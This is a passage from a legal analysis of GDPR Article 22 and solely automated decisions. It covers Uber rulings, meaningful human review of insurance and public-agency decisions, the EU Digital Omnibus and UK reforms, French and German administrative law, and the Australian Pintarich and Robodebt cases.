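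The court gave two other judgments that day, one on Uber and one on Ola, another ride-hailing company. London drivers had asked how the companies' software matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated how likely a driver was to be committing fraud. Metikoš reports that the court largely granted these requests. It limited the right to such explanations to solely automated decisions with significant effects, so it evidently thought that most of these systems made such decisions. The companies had to disclose the factors in the decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, and the company incurred a penalty of €584,000.

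The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since written more detailed guidance. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), equates a decision based solely on automated processing with one in which "there is no meaningful human intervention". Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that, in the final version of July 2025, the authority expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used. A doctor who only checks that the forecast follows from the patient's age and diagnosis would not meet that standard if the notes also record a wound infection.

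In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions made without human involvement. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and blocked others, sometimes permanently, for low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data-protection authority, cites "the complete absence of human intervention" and the income drivers lost while blocked. Uber has ended the violations and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

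The fine covered temporary blocks, so it also matters to an insurer that stops payment automatically and has a doctor review the file a week later. The interruption may itself be a solely automated decision, since the patient has to pay for that week or leave.

A collective claim from 2026 would extend Article 22 beyond blocked accounts. In de Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation alleges that Uber breaks the article's ban when its software sets the pay for each trip and chooses the driver. If the foundation wins, the article could also cover software that calculates insurance payouts, even when the insurer accepts the claim.

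The table applies these rulings and guidelines to the German version of the rehabilitation claim. None of the sources discussed here reports a court decision on such a case, so the answers are predictions.

| What happens on day 14 | Is the refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|
| The payment system stops paying and nobody looks | Yes |
| The system suspends payment and a doctor reads the file a week later | The suspension probably is |
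| Two doctors sign a batch of refusals without opening the files | Probably, as in the Uber judgment |
| A doctor reads the file and could add days, but ends payment at the forecast date in almost every case | Probably not, though a vendor's forecast might be, as in SCHUFA |
| A doctor reads the file and often departs from the forecast | No |

### How a signature can reduce protection

An insurer that openly lets software refuse claims needs an exception to the ban in Article 22. If it relies on its contract with the patient or on her explicit consent, it must let her put her view to a person and contest the refusal. Article 22 does not require this when a doctor signs each refusal after a genuine review, which is reasonable because the doctor has already done the work the safeguards are meant to secure. But if the doctor barely looks and nobody can prove it, the patient gets no proper review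 before the refusal and has no right under Article 22 to demand one afterwards.

The patient may also lose her right to an explanation if a doctor makes the final decision. Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting that right to solely automated decisions, because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final choice. The Dutch authority's 2026 draft guidance on explanations also concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). A patient who suspects that the doctor only copied the forecast must therefore prove it before she can insist on an explanation, even though she may need the explanation as evidence.

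How much worse off she is depends on how often people object. Let s be the share of wrongful refusals that the doctor catches before signing, k the share of wrongly refused patients who would contest an automated refusal, and c the share of contested errors that a reviewer corrects. If the signature takes away the only right to contest, patients as a group are worse off with it when

s < k × c.

Suppose 10% of wrongly refused patients would contest the decision and reviewers would correct 80% of the contested errors. Open automation would then correct 8 of every 100 wrongful refusals. A doctor who caught only 5 would leave patients worse off, but one who caught 20 would protect them better, and before they lost any care. If half of the patients contested, the doctor would have to catch 40 to do as well.

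Few American patients appeal, so even a mediocre human sign-off may do more good than a right that hardly anyone uses. The difficulty is serious when the sign-off is nearly worthless, or when the insurer tells patients plainly that software refused them and makes it easy to object.

### Replies to the difficulty

One reply is that, under the Uber judgment, a token signature does not take a decision outside Article 22. On this view, the law already treats the careless doctor's refusal as solely automated, and the patient keeps all her rights. The court also made her task easier by holding the lack of evidence against Uber instead of asking the drivers to prove what had happened in Kraków. But someone still has to sue. The drivers lost in 2021 and won only in 2023, with a union's help, which is too slow for a patient who must leave a rehabilitation home in two days.

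She could also rely on SCHUFA, because the vendor's forecast may itself be a solely automated decision, regardless of how carefully the doctor signs off. This argument is most useful where a separate company produced the forecast and the insurer nearly always follows it.

Some of her other rights don't depend on whether the decision was automated. Under the GDPR, she can ask for the personal data the insurer holds about her, and the insurer must keep those data accurate. She could discover that her record omits the wound infection and have it corrected, but she could not learn from a copy of her data how much weight the forecast had. She can also sue the insurer for breach of contract.

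Regulators could also separate the right to an explanation from the ban. Metikoš points out that Austria's data-protection authority did so in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers this reading and thinks the regulation's wording allows it. This reading would let the patient see how the forecast worked without first proving that the doctor had done nothing.

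Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, question whether requiring a person to take part in every decision is the right form of protection. They compare a compulsory sign-off to a gate, because no decision can take effect until a person approves it. An overseer is more like a switch, because the system runs without that person, who can step in to change or stop it. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case may do so without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux therefore argue that the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, may protect people better than the human approval that Article 22 seems to demand.

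Their criticism applies more to the wording of Article 22 than to how regulators and the Amsterdam court have interpreted it, since both require more than a person's presence. An overseer might notice that the insurer's doctors end care on the forecast date even for patients with infections, a pattern no single doctor would see. But the overseer would not normally read this woman's file, and the AI Act's standard applies only if the insurer's software counts as high-risk.

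A legislature could avoid the difficulty by granting a right to appeal a refusal whether software or a person made it, as the American employer-plan rule does. An insurer would then have to reconsider the case on appeal even if a doctor had signed the refusal, however carefully the doctor had reviewed it.

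## When solely automated decisions are allowed and what the person affected can demand

Under the GDPR, a German insurer may not let software end payment on day 14 without a doctor's involvement unless one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person affected, a law must authorise it, or the person must have explicitly consented. Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for health data and other sensitive data, such as ethnicity. Health insurers can hardly decide a claim without health data, so they have to satisfy both rules.

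### Contract, law and consent

The contract exception seems to suit insurance well. A policy obliges the insurer to pay valid claims, so deciding claims is part of performing the contract. But the insurer must also show that it needs to decide by software alone. Under guidelines that Europe's regulators revised in 2018, automation is not necessary if the organisation could achieve the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means, which may include having an employee read the claim.

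Suppose a storm brings a home insurer 20,000 claims in a week, and each takes an employee 15 minutes. Those 5,000 hours of work would take 100 employees, each working 35 hours a week, about ten days. The insurer could argue that people with holes in their roofs can't wait that long. This is a good argument for letting software approve the clear claims at once, but a weaker one for letting it refuse claims, because employees who no longer read the clear claims would have time for the doubtful ones.

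Under the exception for decisions authorised by law, a legislature can allow solely automated decisions in a particular field, but the law must itself protect the people affected. Article 22(3) lists minimum safeguards only for decisions based on a contract or consent, so a legislature has some freedom to design its own.

Consent must be explicit, so the person has to expressly agree to an automated decision. Filing a claim is not enough. Consent must also be free. An insurer that sold cover only to people who accepted automated refusals would probably fail that requirement, since it could have employees review the claims instead. It would be more likely to meet it if it let people choose between a quick answer from software and a slower one from a person.

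People can withdraw consent at any time. If the woman with the broken hip withdrew hers on day 12, the insurer could no longer rely on it to let software end payment on day 14. Withdrawing it on day 15 would not undo that decision.

### The stricter rule for health data

Article 22(4), as summarised in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), allows solely automated decisions to use sensitive data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. The public-interest ground needs a basis in EU or national law. In either case, the organisation must have suitable safeguards in place.

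The contract exception is therefore never enough by itself for a decision based on health data. The 14-day forecast, for instance, uses the woman's diagnosis, and even a bill from the rehabilitation home reveals something about her health. The stricter rule applies less often to other insurers. A car insurer needs health data to assess a driver's neck injury, but not to assess a dented door.

Without a suitable statute, a health insurer has to ask for explicit consent. A patient who needs an answer within two days may not feel free to refuse, which makes her consent a weak basis for the decision.

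### Germany's rule for insurance claims

Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows solely automated decisions on benefits under an insurance contract in two situations. In both, insurers can use health data without asking for consent, presumably on the public-interest ground, but they must take specific measures to protect the data.

Section 37 lets an insurer use software alone to grant a request in full. This helps people who have no contract with the insurer, such as a driver whose car was hit by one of its customers, because the contract exception would not cover their claims.

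The insurer may also use software alone to apply binding rules on what it pays for medical treatment, even if the patient then receives less than she asked for. For example, if a fee schedule caps the price of an examination at €46 and the doctor bills €70, a program can refuse the €24 above the cap. The insurer must then let the patient obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. It must tell her about these rights no later than when it tells her that it won't pay in full.

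Ending payment on day 14 is different because it depends on whether the woman still needs daily care, a medical judgement that a fee schedule can't settle. Section 37 therefore does not appear to authorise the refusal, and the insurer needs either her explicit consent or a doctor who takes a real part in the decision.

Most people in Germany belong to public health funds, whose decisions come under social law instead. The rules would probably apply to a privately insured patient as follows.

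| What the software decides alone | Allowed without the patient's explicit consent? |
|---|---|
| It approves every day of care that the home requested | Yes, under section 37 |
| It cuts a doctor's bill to the maximum in the fee schedule | Yes, under section 37, with safeguards |
| It refuses more days because the patient no longer needs care | No |
| It refuses payment because the policy has lapsed | Possibly, under the contract exception, if it uses no health data |

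This resembles the American insurers' practice of automating approvals but not medical refusals, and it has the same weakness when the approved days run out. If the home asked for 21 days and the software approved 14, section 37 does not cover the decision because the insurer has not granted the request in full. If the home asked for 14 days and received them, section 37 covers the decision, and payment stops on day 14 without any refusal. An insurer could exploit this with an online form that lets homes request no more days than the software has forecast.

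### How a patient would use the safeguards

When an insurer relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) gives the patient at least the right to have a human intervene, to put her side of the case and to challenge the result. The article does not set out a procedure for exercising these rights, but other parts of the GDPR supply some of the missing steps.

The patient first has to discover that software made the decision. Organisations must disclose solely automated decision-making when they collect someone's data, and again if the person asks. An insurer may have done this in a privacy notice the patient received when she bought her policy, and Article 22(3) does not expressly require the refusal letter to mention software. Section 37 is better for the patient here because she learns of her rights by the time she learns of the refusal.

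She can then ask the insurer to have a person look at the case, normally free of charge. The insurer must tell her within a month what it has done about her request, or within three months if the request is complex. Medicare Advantage's fast-track appeals are much quicker. Article 22 doesn't oblige the insurer to keep paying in the meantime. If the rehabilitation home charged €300 a day, waiting a month there would cost her €9,000.

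When she gives her view, she can send the therapist's notes about her walking frame and the records of her infection. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything she adds. A reviewer who only ran the program again would produce a second automated decision, even if the new forecast took the infection into account.

She contests the decision by arguing that the result is wrong and asking the reviewer to change it. The article does not specify how strictly the reviewer must examine the first result, or who has to prove what. It does not require written reasons, although the GDPR's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision. If the insurer stands by its refusal, she can complain to the data-protection authority or go to court. The authority would examine whether the insurer had given her a real review. To prove that she needed more therapy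 and recover its cost, she would probably have to sue under the insurance contract.

### The reviewer may remain anonymous

Article 22(3) requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the insurer chooses the person. The article does not require a doctor, a senior employee or someone independent of the team that runs the software. The 2018 guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and capability to change the decision. A trained clerk could meet that standard in a dispute over the fee schedule, but could hardly do so without medical training if the dispute were over whether an infected wound still needs daily care.

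The American appeal rules are more precise. Medicare Advantage requires a physician to decide an appeal about medical necessity, and an employer plan must consult a suitable health professional and name that person if the patient asks.

The GDPR does not expressly entitle the patient to the reviewer's name. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that the right of access does not generally extend to the names of employees who acted on their employer's instructions. It made an exception where the person needs a name to exercise their data-protection rights effectively, provided the employees' rights are also taken into account.

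The woman with the broken hip could try to use that exception by arguing that she can't tell whether the intervention was real without knowing who carried it out. But the insurer could answer much of that argument by disclosing the reviewer's position and qualifications without the name. The GDPR also requires the insurer to be able to show that it followed the rules, so it has a good reason to record who reviewed the case, even if the patient never learns the name.

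### The explanation the person can demand

A patient can contest a forecast more effectively if she knows how the program reached it. In the leading case on such explanations, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's finances too weak.

Austria's data-protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret. An Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining enough, but Vienna's city administration declined to enforce that judgment because it considered the agency's answer sufficient. CK challenged the city's decision in a Vienna court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

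On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data. The person must be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The judges suggested that an organisation might instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

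For the rehabilitation claim, the insurer might explain that the program would have forecast 18 days if the woman had been unable to wash herself. Freiesleben and colleagues think this kind of explanation is not enough for contesting a decision. Knowing which data the program used would help her more. If the data did not include her infection, she could object to that omission.

The Court of Justice also limited what organisations can withhold as trade secrets. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

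The procedure still works poorly for a patient, because a vendor that insists on secrecy can make her wait for an authority or a judge to decide. By then she will have left the rehabilitation home. The explanation may be more useful when she sues for the cost of her care or when a regulator examines many similar refusals.

### The proposed European reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that allows them on the same three conditions. It would also have established that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

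A rule that forbids solely automated decisions unless a condition holds permits exactly the same decisions as a rule that allows them only if the condition holds. Turning the ban into a permission would therefore mainly change how courts read doubtful cases. Judges tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might be more generous to organisations under a rule that begins by allowing automation. EU law has framed the matter as a right since a 1995 directive.

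The change to the contract test would have more practical effect. A homeowner claiming for storm damage could no longer overturn an automatic refusal just by pointing out that the insurer had employees who could have read the claim.

Supporters of that change reasonably argue that employees decided loans and insurance claims long before computers did, so if automation were necessary only where no person could make the decision, the contract exception would cover almost nothing. Michael McGrath, the European commissioner responsible for data protection, defends the wider package as a way to give businesses more legal certainty and lower their costs. He denied that simplification meant "lowering standards or weakening protections" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

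EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality. This is a real danger for decisions based on a contract, because the organisation making them has to involve a person only when someone asks. American patients rarely appeal their insurers' decisions, which suggests that few people would ask.

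Health insurers would gain much less than home insurers from a looser contract test, because they would still need explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest before software alone could refuse a claim on the basis of health data.

### What the Council changed

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the proposal. The Council soon rejected the new structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the removal of the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

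The same compromise moved the clarification about contracts into recital 38, one of the explanatory passages before the articles of an EU law. In the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the recital explains that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could make it.

Courts can use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it. A homeowner could still argue that automation was unnecessary because a human review would have been just as effective and less intrusive. The insurer would reply that, under the recital, having employees available does not by itself make automation unnecessary. A judge would then have to decide how much delay or expense makes it necessary, which neither text specifies. Another sentence of the recital would have organisations choose the least intrusive of several equally effective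 automated systems, but it would not help a homeowner who wants a person to decide, because it compares only automated systems.

Some supporters of reform think the Council conceded too much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that several of the Commission's data-protection reforms remain mostly in recitals and regulators' guidance, which are not binding in the way articles are. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules"), the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv similarly says the package has taken a step in the wrong direction.

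Falling back on a recital instead of changing Article 22 is a defensible compromise. It addresses the objection that the contract exception might otherwise cover almost nothing, and it leaves the organisation to justify each use of automation. But a recital would give businesses less of the certainty they wanted than a changed article would.

### The state of negotiations

The governments had expected to settle their position in June 2026. They took it off the agenda after a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Czech industry association AAVIT. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that the governments' ambassadors agreed the negotiating mandate on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of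 the changes first.

*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the last revisions strengthened the protection of trade secrets and asked the Commission to report on the burden on small companies. The October mandate therefore probably treats Article 22 much as the June draft did. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, whose government led the Council's work, said the package would reduce compliance costs while keeping established policy goals (quoted by White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

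Parliament is further behind. Its negotiators presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). The draft would strengthen privacy protections and reverse some of the measures meant to make compliance easier, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy group noyb judged that 248 of the amendments from the European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, would weaken privacy.

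The two institutions can't start negotiating until Parliament has a position. Duball writes that McGrath hoped in November for one in the first quarter of 2027, while an adviser to a member of Parliament told the same conference that the work would probably run past February. Divisions within the EPP have since led Parliament to pause its internal negotiations, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, published in December 2026. The existing Article 22 still applies until an agreed text takes effect.

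### Britain's wider permission

When the United Kingdom left the European Union, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Rijo describes the result as the opposite of the EU's default, because British organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone, subject to safeguards, unless the decisions use sensitive data.

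A British home insurer can therefore let software refuse a claim for a burst pipe without showing that automation is necessary for the contract. The insurer must give the homeowner information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble those in the EU's Article 22(3), but British law states the duty to provide information about the decision more explicitly.

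The rules for health data are still strict. Without the patient's explicit consent to the use of her data, a British health insurer can make a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law, and the insurer also has a ground of substantial public interest. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 provides such a ground for insurance, including the administration of claims. An insurer could rely on it to automate the refusal on day 14 if it could show that the contract required this and that the public interest was substantial enough. A similar route existed under the old Article 22, so the 2025 Act has changed less for health insurers than for home insurers.

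| | EU law now | Commission's 2025 proposal | Council's June 2026 draft | UK law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed on three conditions | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards |
| Can software decide under a contract if a person could do so? | Disputed | Yes | Yes, under a recital | Yes, and no contract is needed |
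| Health data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | As now | As now | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest plus a contract or legal basis |

The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, which puts part of the European regulators' test into law. When an organisation judges whether a person's involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Sign-off by a doctor who always follows the 14-day forecast would therefore be poor evidence of meaningful human involvement.

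Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. They could require a reviewer to read the whole file, or accept something much closer to a signature.

Under the British approach, an organisation does not need to arrange a token sign-off to avoid a ban. An insurer can admit that software refused the claim and tell the customer how to reach a person. That is more honest than putting an employee's name on a decision nobody considered, but it leaves the customer to notice the mistake and object. A customer who cannot resolve the dispute with the insurer can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whether software or a person refused the claim.

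## Court rulings and official decisions that need a human author

Insurers decide claims under a contract, while officials and judges use powers that the law gives their office. An agency that lets software refuse a pension must therefore comply with the law on public decisions as well as the GDPR. French and German legislators have set out when software may decide, but in Australia a court had to determine afterwards whether a letter that no official had read counted as a decision.

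### France's graded rule

Article 47 of France's 1978 data-protection law sets different limits for courts, agencies and appeals. Most of its current content comes from a 2018 reform that adapted the law to the GDPR.

Courts face the strictest limit. They may not base a ruling that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. *Amendement no CL104* (Forteza, 2018), by the National Assembly's rapporteur on the reform, put the same ban into the part of the law that covers criminal-justice data.

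French law bars a judge from basing a burglar's sentence on a program's estimate of how impulsive the burglar is. The ban does not contain the word "solely", so it applies even if the judge also reads the whole file. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the state supreme court held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, provided the score does not determine the sentence. The French ban does not stop a judge from searching case law with software or using a program to calculate damages.

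Agencies have more freedom and may decide an individual's case by software alone if it uses no health data or other sensitive data. Such a decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and since July 2020 it has been void if it does not. *France* (Lanna, 2026) lists family allowances, unemployment benefit and the allocation of university places among the fields where French authorities rely on algorithms.

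An administrative appeal asks an agency, or the authority above it, to reconsider a decision. A person must take part in deciding the appeal, even if the claimant wins.

| Type of decision in France | Can software be the only basis? | Can software be part of the basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling that assesses a person's behaviour | No | Not if it evaluates the person's personality |
| Agency's first decision, without sensitive data | Yes, with notice and a right to appeal | Yes |
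| Agency's first decision, with sensitive data | No | Yes |
| Agency's decision on an appeal | No | Yes |

However, French law does not require the agency to answer the appeal, and generally treats it as rejected after two months of silence. An agency can therefore reject an appeal without any person or program considering it, even though software may not reject one alone. The claimant can then go to court, where a judge will look at the case.

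### The Conseil constitutionnel's reasons

In May 2018 a group of senators asked the Conseil constitutionnel, which can review French laws before they take effect, to strike down the permission for agencies to base decisions on an algorithm alone. They argued that an agency doing so would give up its power to assess individual situations. They were especially worried about self-learning programs, which can revise the rules they apply, because an agency using one might not know which rules had produced its decision. They also argued that such a program would in effect be making regulations, a power that the constitution gives mainly to the prime minister.

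In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel rejected these arguments. It reasoned that the agency still assesses each person's situation, using an algorithm that applies rules and criteria the controller has defined in advance. The reform allowed agencies to apply only existing law, so the government had not handed its power to make regulations to a machine. On this view, an automated decision's human authors are the people who set the criteria, even if they never see the claimant's file.

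The judges relied on three conditions. The agency must announce the use of the algorithm and explain its main features on request, the person must be able to appeal, and the program must not process sensitive data. Because of the duty to explain, a French agency that can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret may not use it as the only basis for a decision and must return to human decision-making. In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, by contrast, a claim of secrecy led to a weighing of interests.

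On appeal, the agency must decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm ("sans pouvoir se fonder exclusivement sur l'algorithme"). If the case goes to court, the judge may order the agency to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.

The requirement that the rules exist in advance limits the use of self-learning systems. The controller must keep control of the algorithm as it changes and be able to explain to each person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how it processed their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an agency may not base a decision solely on a program that can revise its own rules without the controller's supervision and approval.

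The ruling allows some uses of machine learning. An agency could train a program on past cases, have officials test and approve it, and keep it fixed until the next approved update. A large language model that stays the same between updates would meet this requirement. It would be more likely to fail the duty to explain, since the agency would have to show in detail how the model reached its result in one person's case, and the model's own account of its reasoning may be inaccurate.

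All these conditions apply only when software is the sole basis of the decision. If an official takes part, the ban on using sensitive data does not apply, although some disclosure duties remain. An agency can therefore avoid the strictest conditions by adding a person who does very little. Court rulings and research have questioned how substantial human intervention is in decisions that agencies call only "partially automated", according to a report on the website of Vie publique, the French government's public-information service.

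### Germany's two conditions

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (reproduced in LexMea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) lets an agency fully automate a binding decision in an individual case if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation ("Beurteilungsspielraum"). Discretion is a choice between several lawful results, such as whether to waive a fee. A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether a legal condition is met, as when examiners grade an essay. Courts review that judgement only to a limited extent.

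French law gives agencies a general permission to automate decisions, with safeguards, while in Germany legislators have to approve automation for each kind of decision. For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, part of a law on the fee that households pay for public broadcasting, lets the regional broadcaster issue fee notices fully automatically, again only where it has no discretion or margin of appreciation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, list these notices and vehicle registration among the few practical examples so far.

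A question can be hard for software even when the agency has no discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". A court can fully review whether such an interest exists, so the agency has no discretion, but deciding it takes judgement that a simple program can't make. Whether a patient still needs daily care may be a similar question. Conversely, an agency may formally have discretion but only one lawful way to use it in a given case, and full automation may then be permissible.

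The separate codes for tax and social benefits allow full automation unless something in the individual case gives officials a reason to deal with it themselves. For example, a public health fund member with an infected wound could argue that the infection was such a reason. Taxpayers can make an official look at their return by filling in a special section of the form. The general act has no such trigger for human review, but it requires an agency that uses automation to consider any relevant facts a person supplies that the automated process would have missed.

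Under German law, an agency's written decision must ordinarily carry the signature or name of the responsible official, but a decision issued with automatic equipment may omit both. The agency is still identifiable and answers for the decision, so a citizen can sue it even when no official is named.

According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars tend to think that an automated decision without the legal basis that section 35a requires is unlawful but not automatically void, and the error may be irrelevant if it did not affect the result. A claimant who proves only that no official took part may therefore gain little. A decision that required discretion is more vulnerable, however, and could be void because no one exercised the discretion.

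Seven German states have copied section 35a. Bavaria left out the ban on automating discretion in 2022, but it requires agencies to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings in person whenever they decide by fully automated means. This could help claimants more than the ban would, because they can always talk to someone. A draft on the Austrian Parliament's website would allow fully automated written decisions in general administrative procedure and in cases about administrative offences.

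### The tax letter that was not a decision

In Australia, the issue reached the courts through a letter that a taxpayer had welcomed. *'It is a bad look'*, an article in the *eJournal of Tax Research*, reports that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had assessed a Mr Pintarich as owing about A$1.1 million, including some A$300,000 in general interest charge, the interest on late tax. Pintarich asked the ATO to cancel the interest, which it has legal discretion to do, and to agree to a payment arrangement.

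The ATO replied on 8 December 2014, agreeing to accept a single payment of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 (letter reproduced in The Tax Institute, 2018). The letter described this as the payout figure, including interest. It was unsigned but had the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation printed at the bottom. Pintarich paid the full amount on the due date.

An ATO officer had typed information into a "template bulk issue letter", and the computer had produced the text. Primerus, a network of law firms, reports that the officer did not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the words about interest had got into it. The officer said that no one had decided to cancel the interest. When Pintarich's side asked for clarification, the ATO replied that it was still considering the request. It later cancelled only part of the interest, to allow for its own delay.

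Pintarich argued in court that the letter was already a use of the Deputy Commissioner's power to cancel the interest, so the Deputy Commissioner could not use that power again to reach a different result. His argument depended on whether the letter contained a decision. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), Justice Tracey held that it did not. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the judge found no evidence that an authorised officer had gone through the necessary deliberation, assessment or analysis.

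In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia divided two to one on appeal. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, applied a test from an earlier immigration case: a decision requires that someone reach a conclusion through a mental process and that an outward act express it. The tax office's letter was an outward act, but no official had reached the conclusion it seemed to express. The majority thought the facts unusual and did not expect their ruling to unsettle ordinary tax decisions.

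Justice Kerr dissented. Automated systems already made decisions in bulk for Australian government departments, and Kerr thought the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with how agencies actually decide. The judge pointed out that in commerce "machines make contracts with machines". Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* sets out two further objections. The first is that officials should not be able to disown what they have put in writing by saying they privately thought otherwise. The second is that the majority's approach let the ATO treat half of the letter, the payment arrangement, as binding and the other half as having no effect.

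The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, so Pintarich still owed the remaining interest. The Australian Lawyers Alliance (2019) concluded that clients can't safely rely on such a letter, even one in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Australian courts also rarely let a mistaken assurance stop an official from using a statutory power later, so Pintarich had no obvious second argument.

The dissent's rule seems better for the person who receives the letter, because he has only the letter and cannot check what the official thought. The majority's test also rewards carelessness, since the ATO would have found it much harder to deny having decided if the officer had skimmed the letter and approved it. Failing to consider the case counted against the US Secretary of Agriculture in *Morgan* and would undo an order that burdened the traders, whereas in *Pintarich* it helped the ATO and undid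 a promise on which the taxpayer had acted.

The majority still had a serious point. Parliament gave the power to cancel interest to the tax commissioner and those acting for the commissioner. If the output of any faulty template counted as a use of that power, a programming error might cancel interest for thousands of people without anyone choosing to. A legislature can deal with this by specifying in statute whose decision a program's output is. Australian social security law, for example, treats a decision made by an approved computer program as the decision of the department's secretary.

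A private insurer would find the majority's argument harder to use. If a template letter mistakenly promised the woman with the broken hip 21 days of care, a court applying ordinary contract law would generally ask how a reasonable reader would understand it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government calculated welfare debts by an invalid method between 2015 and 2019. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office held only annual figures, so the system spread a person's earnings evenly:

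average fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26.

A person might earn A$26,000 between July and December, lose the job, and then correctly report no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, those earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The person therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income over the 13 fortnights on benefits.

Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch with tax records normally investigated it, asking the employer for payslips if necessary. The scheme removed most of that work and left people to disprove its income averages, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years before. At its peak, the system started about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

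Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions. Decisions at Carney's level were private and did not bind the department in other cases, so it could correct one person's debt and keep using the same method for everyone else. It did so for more than two years.

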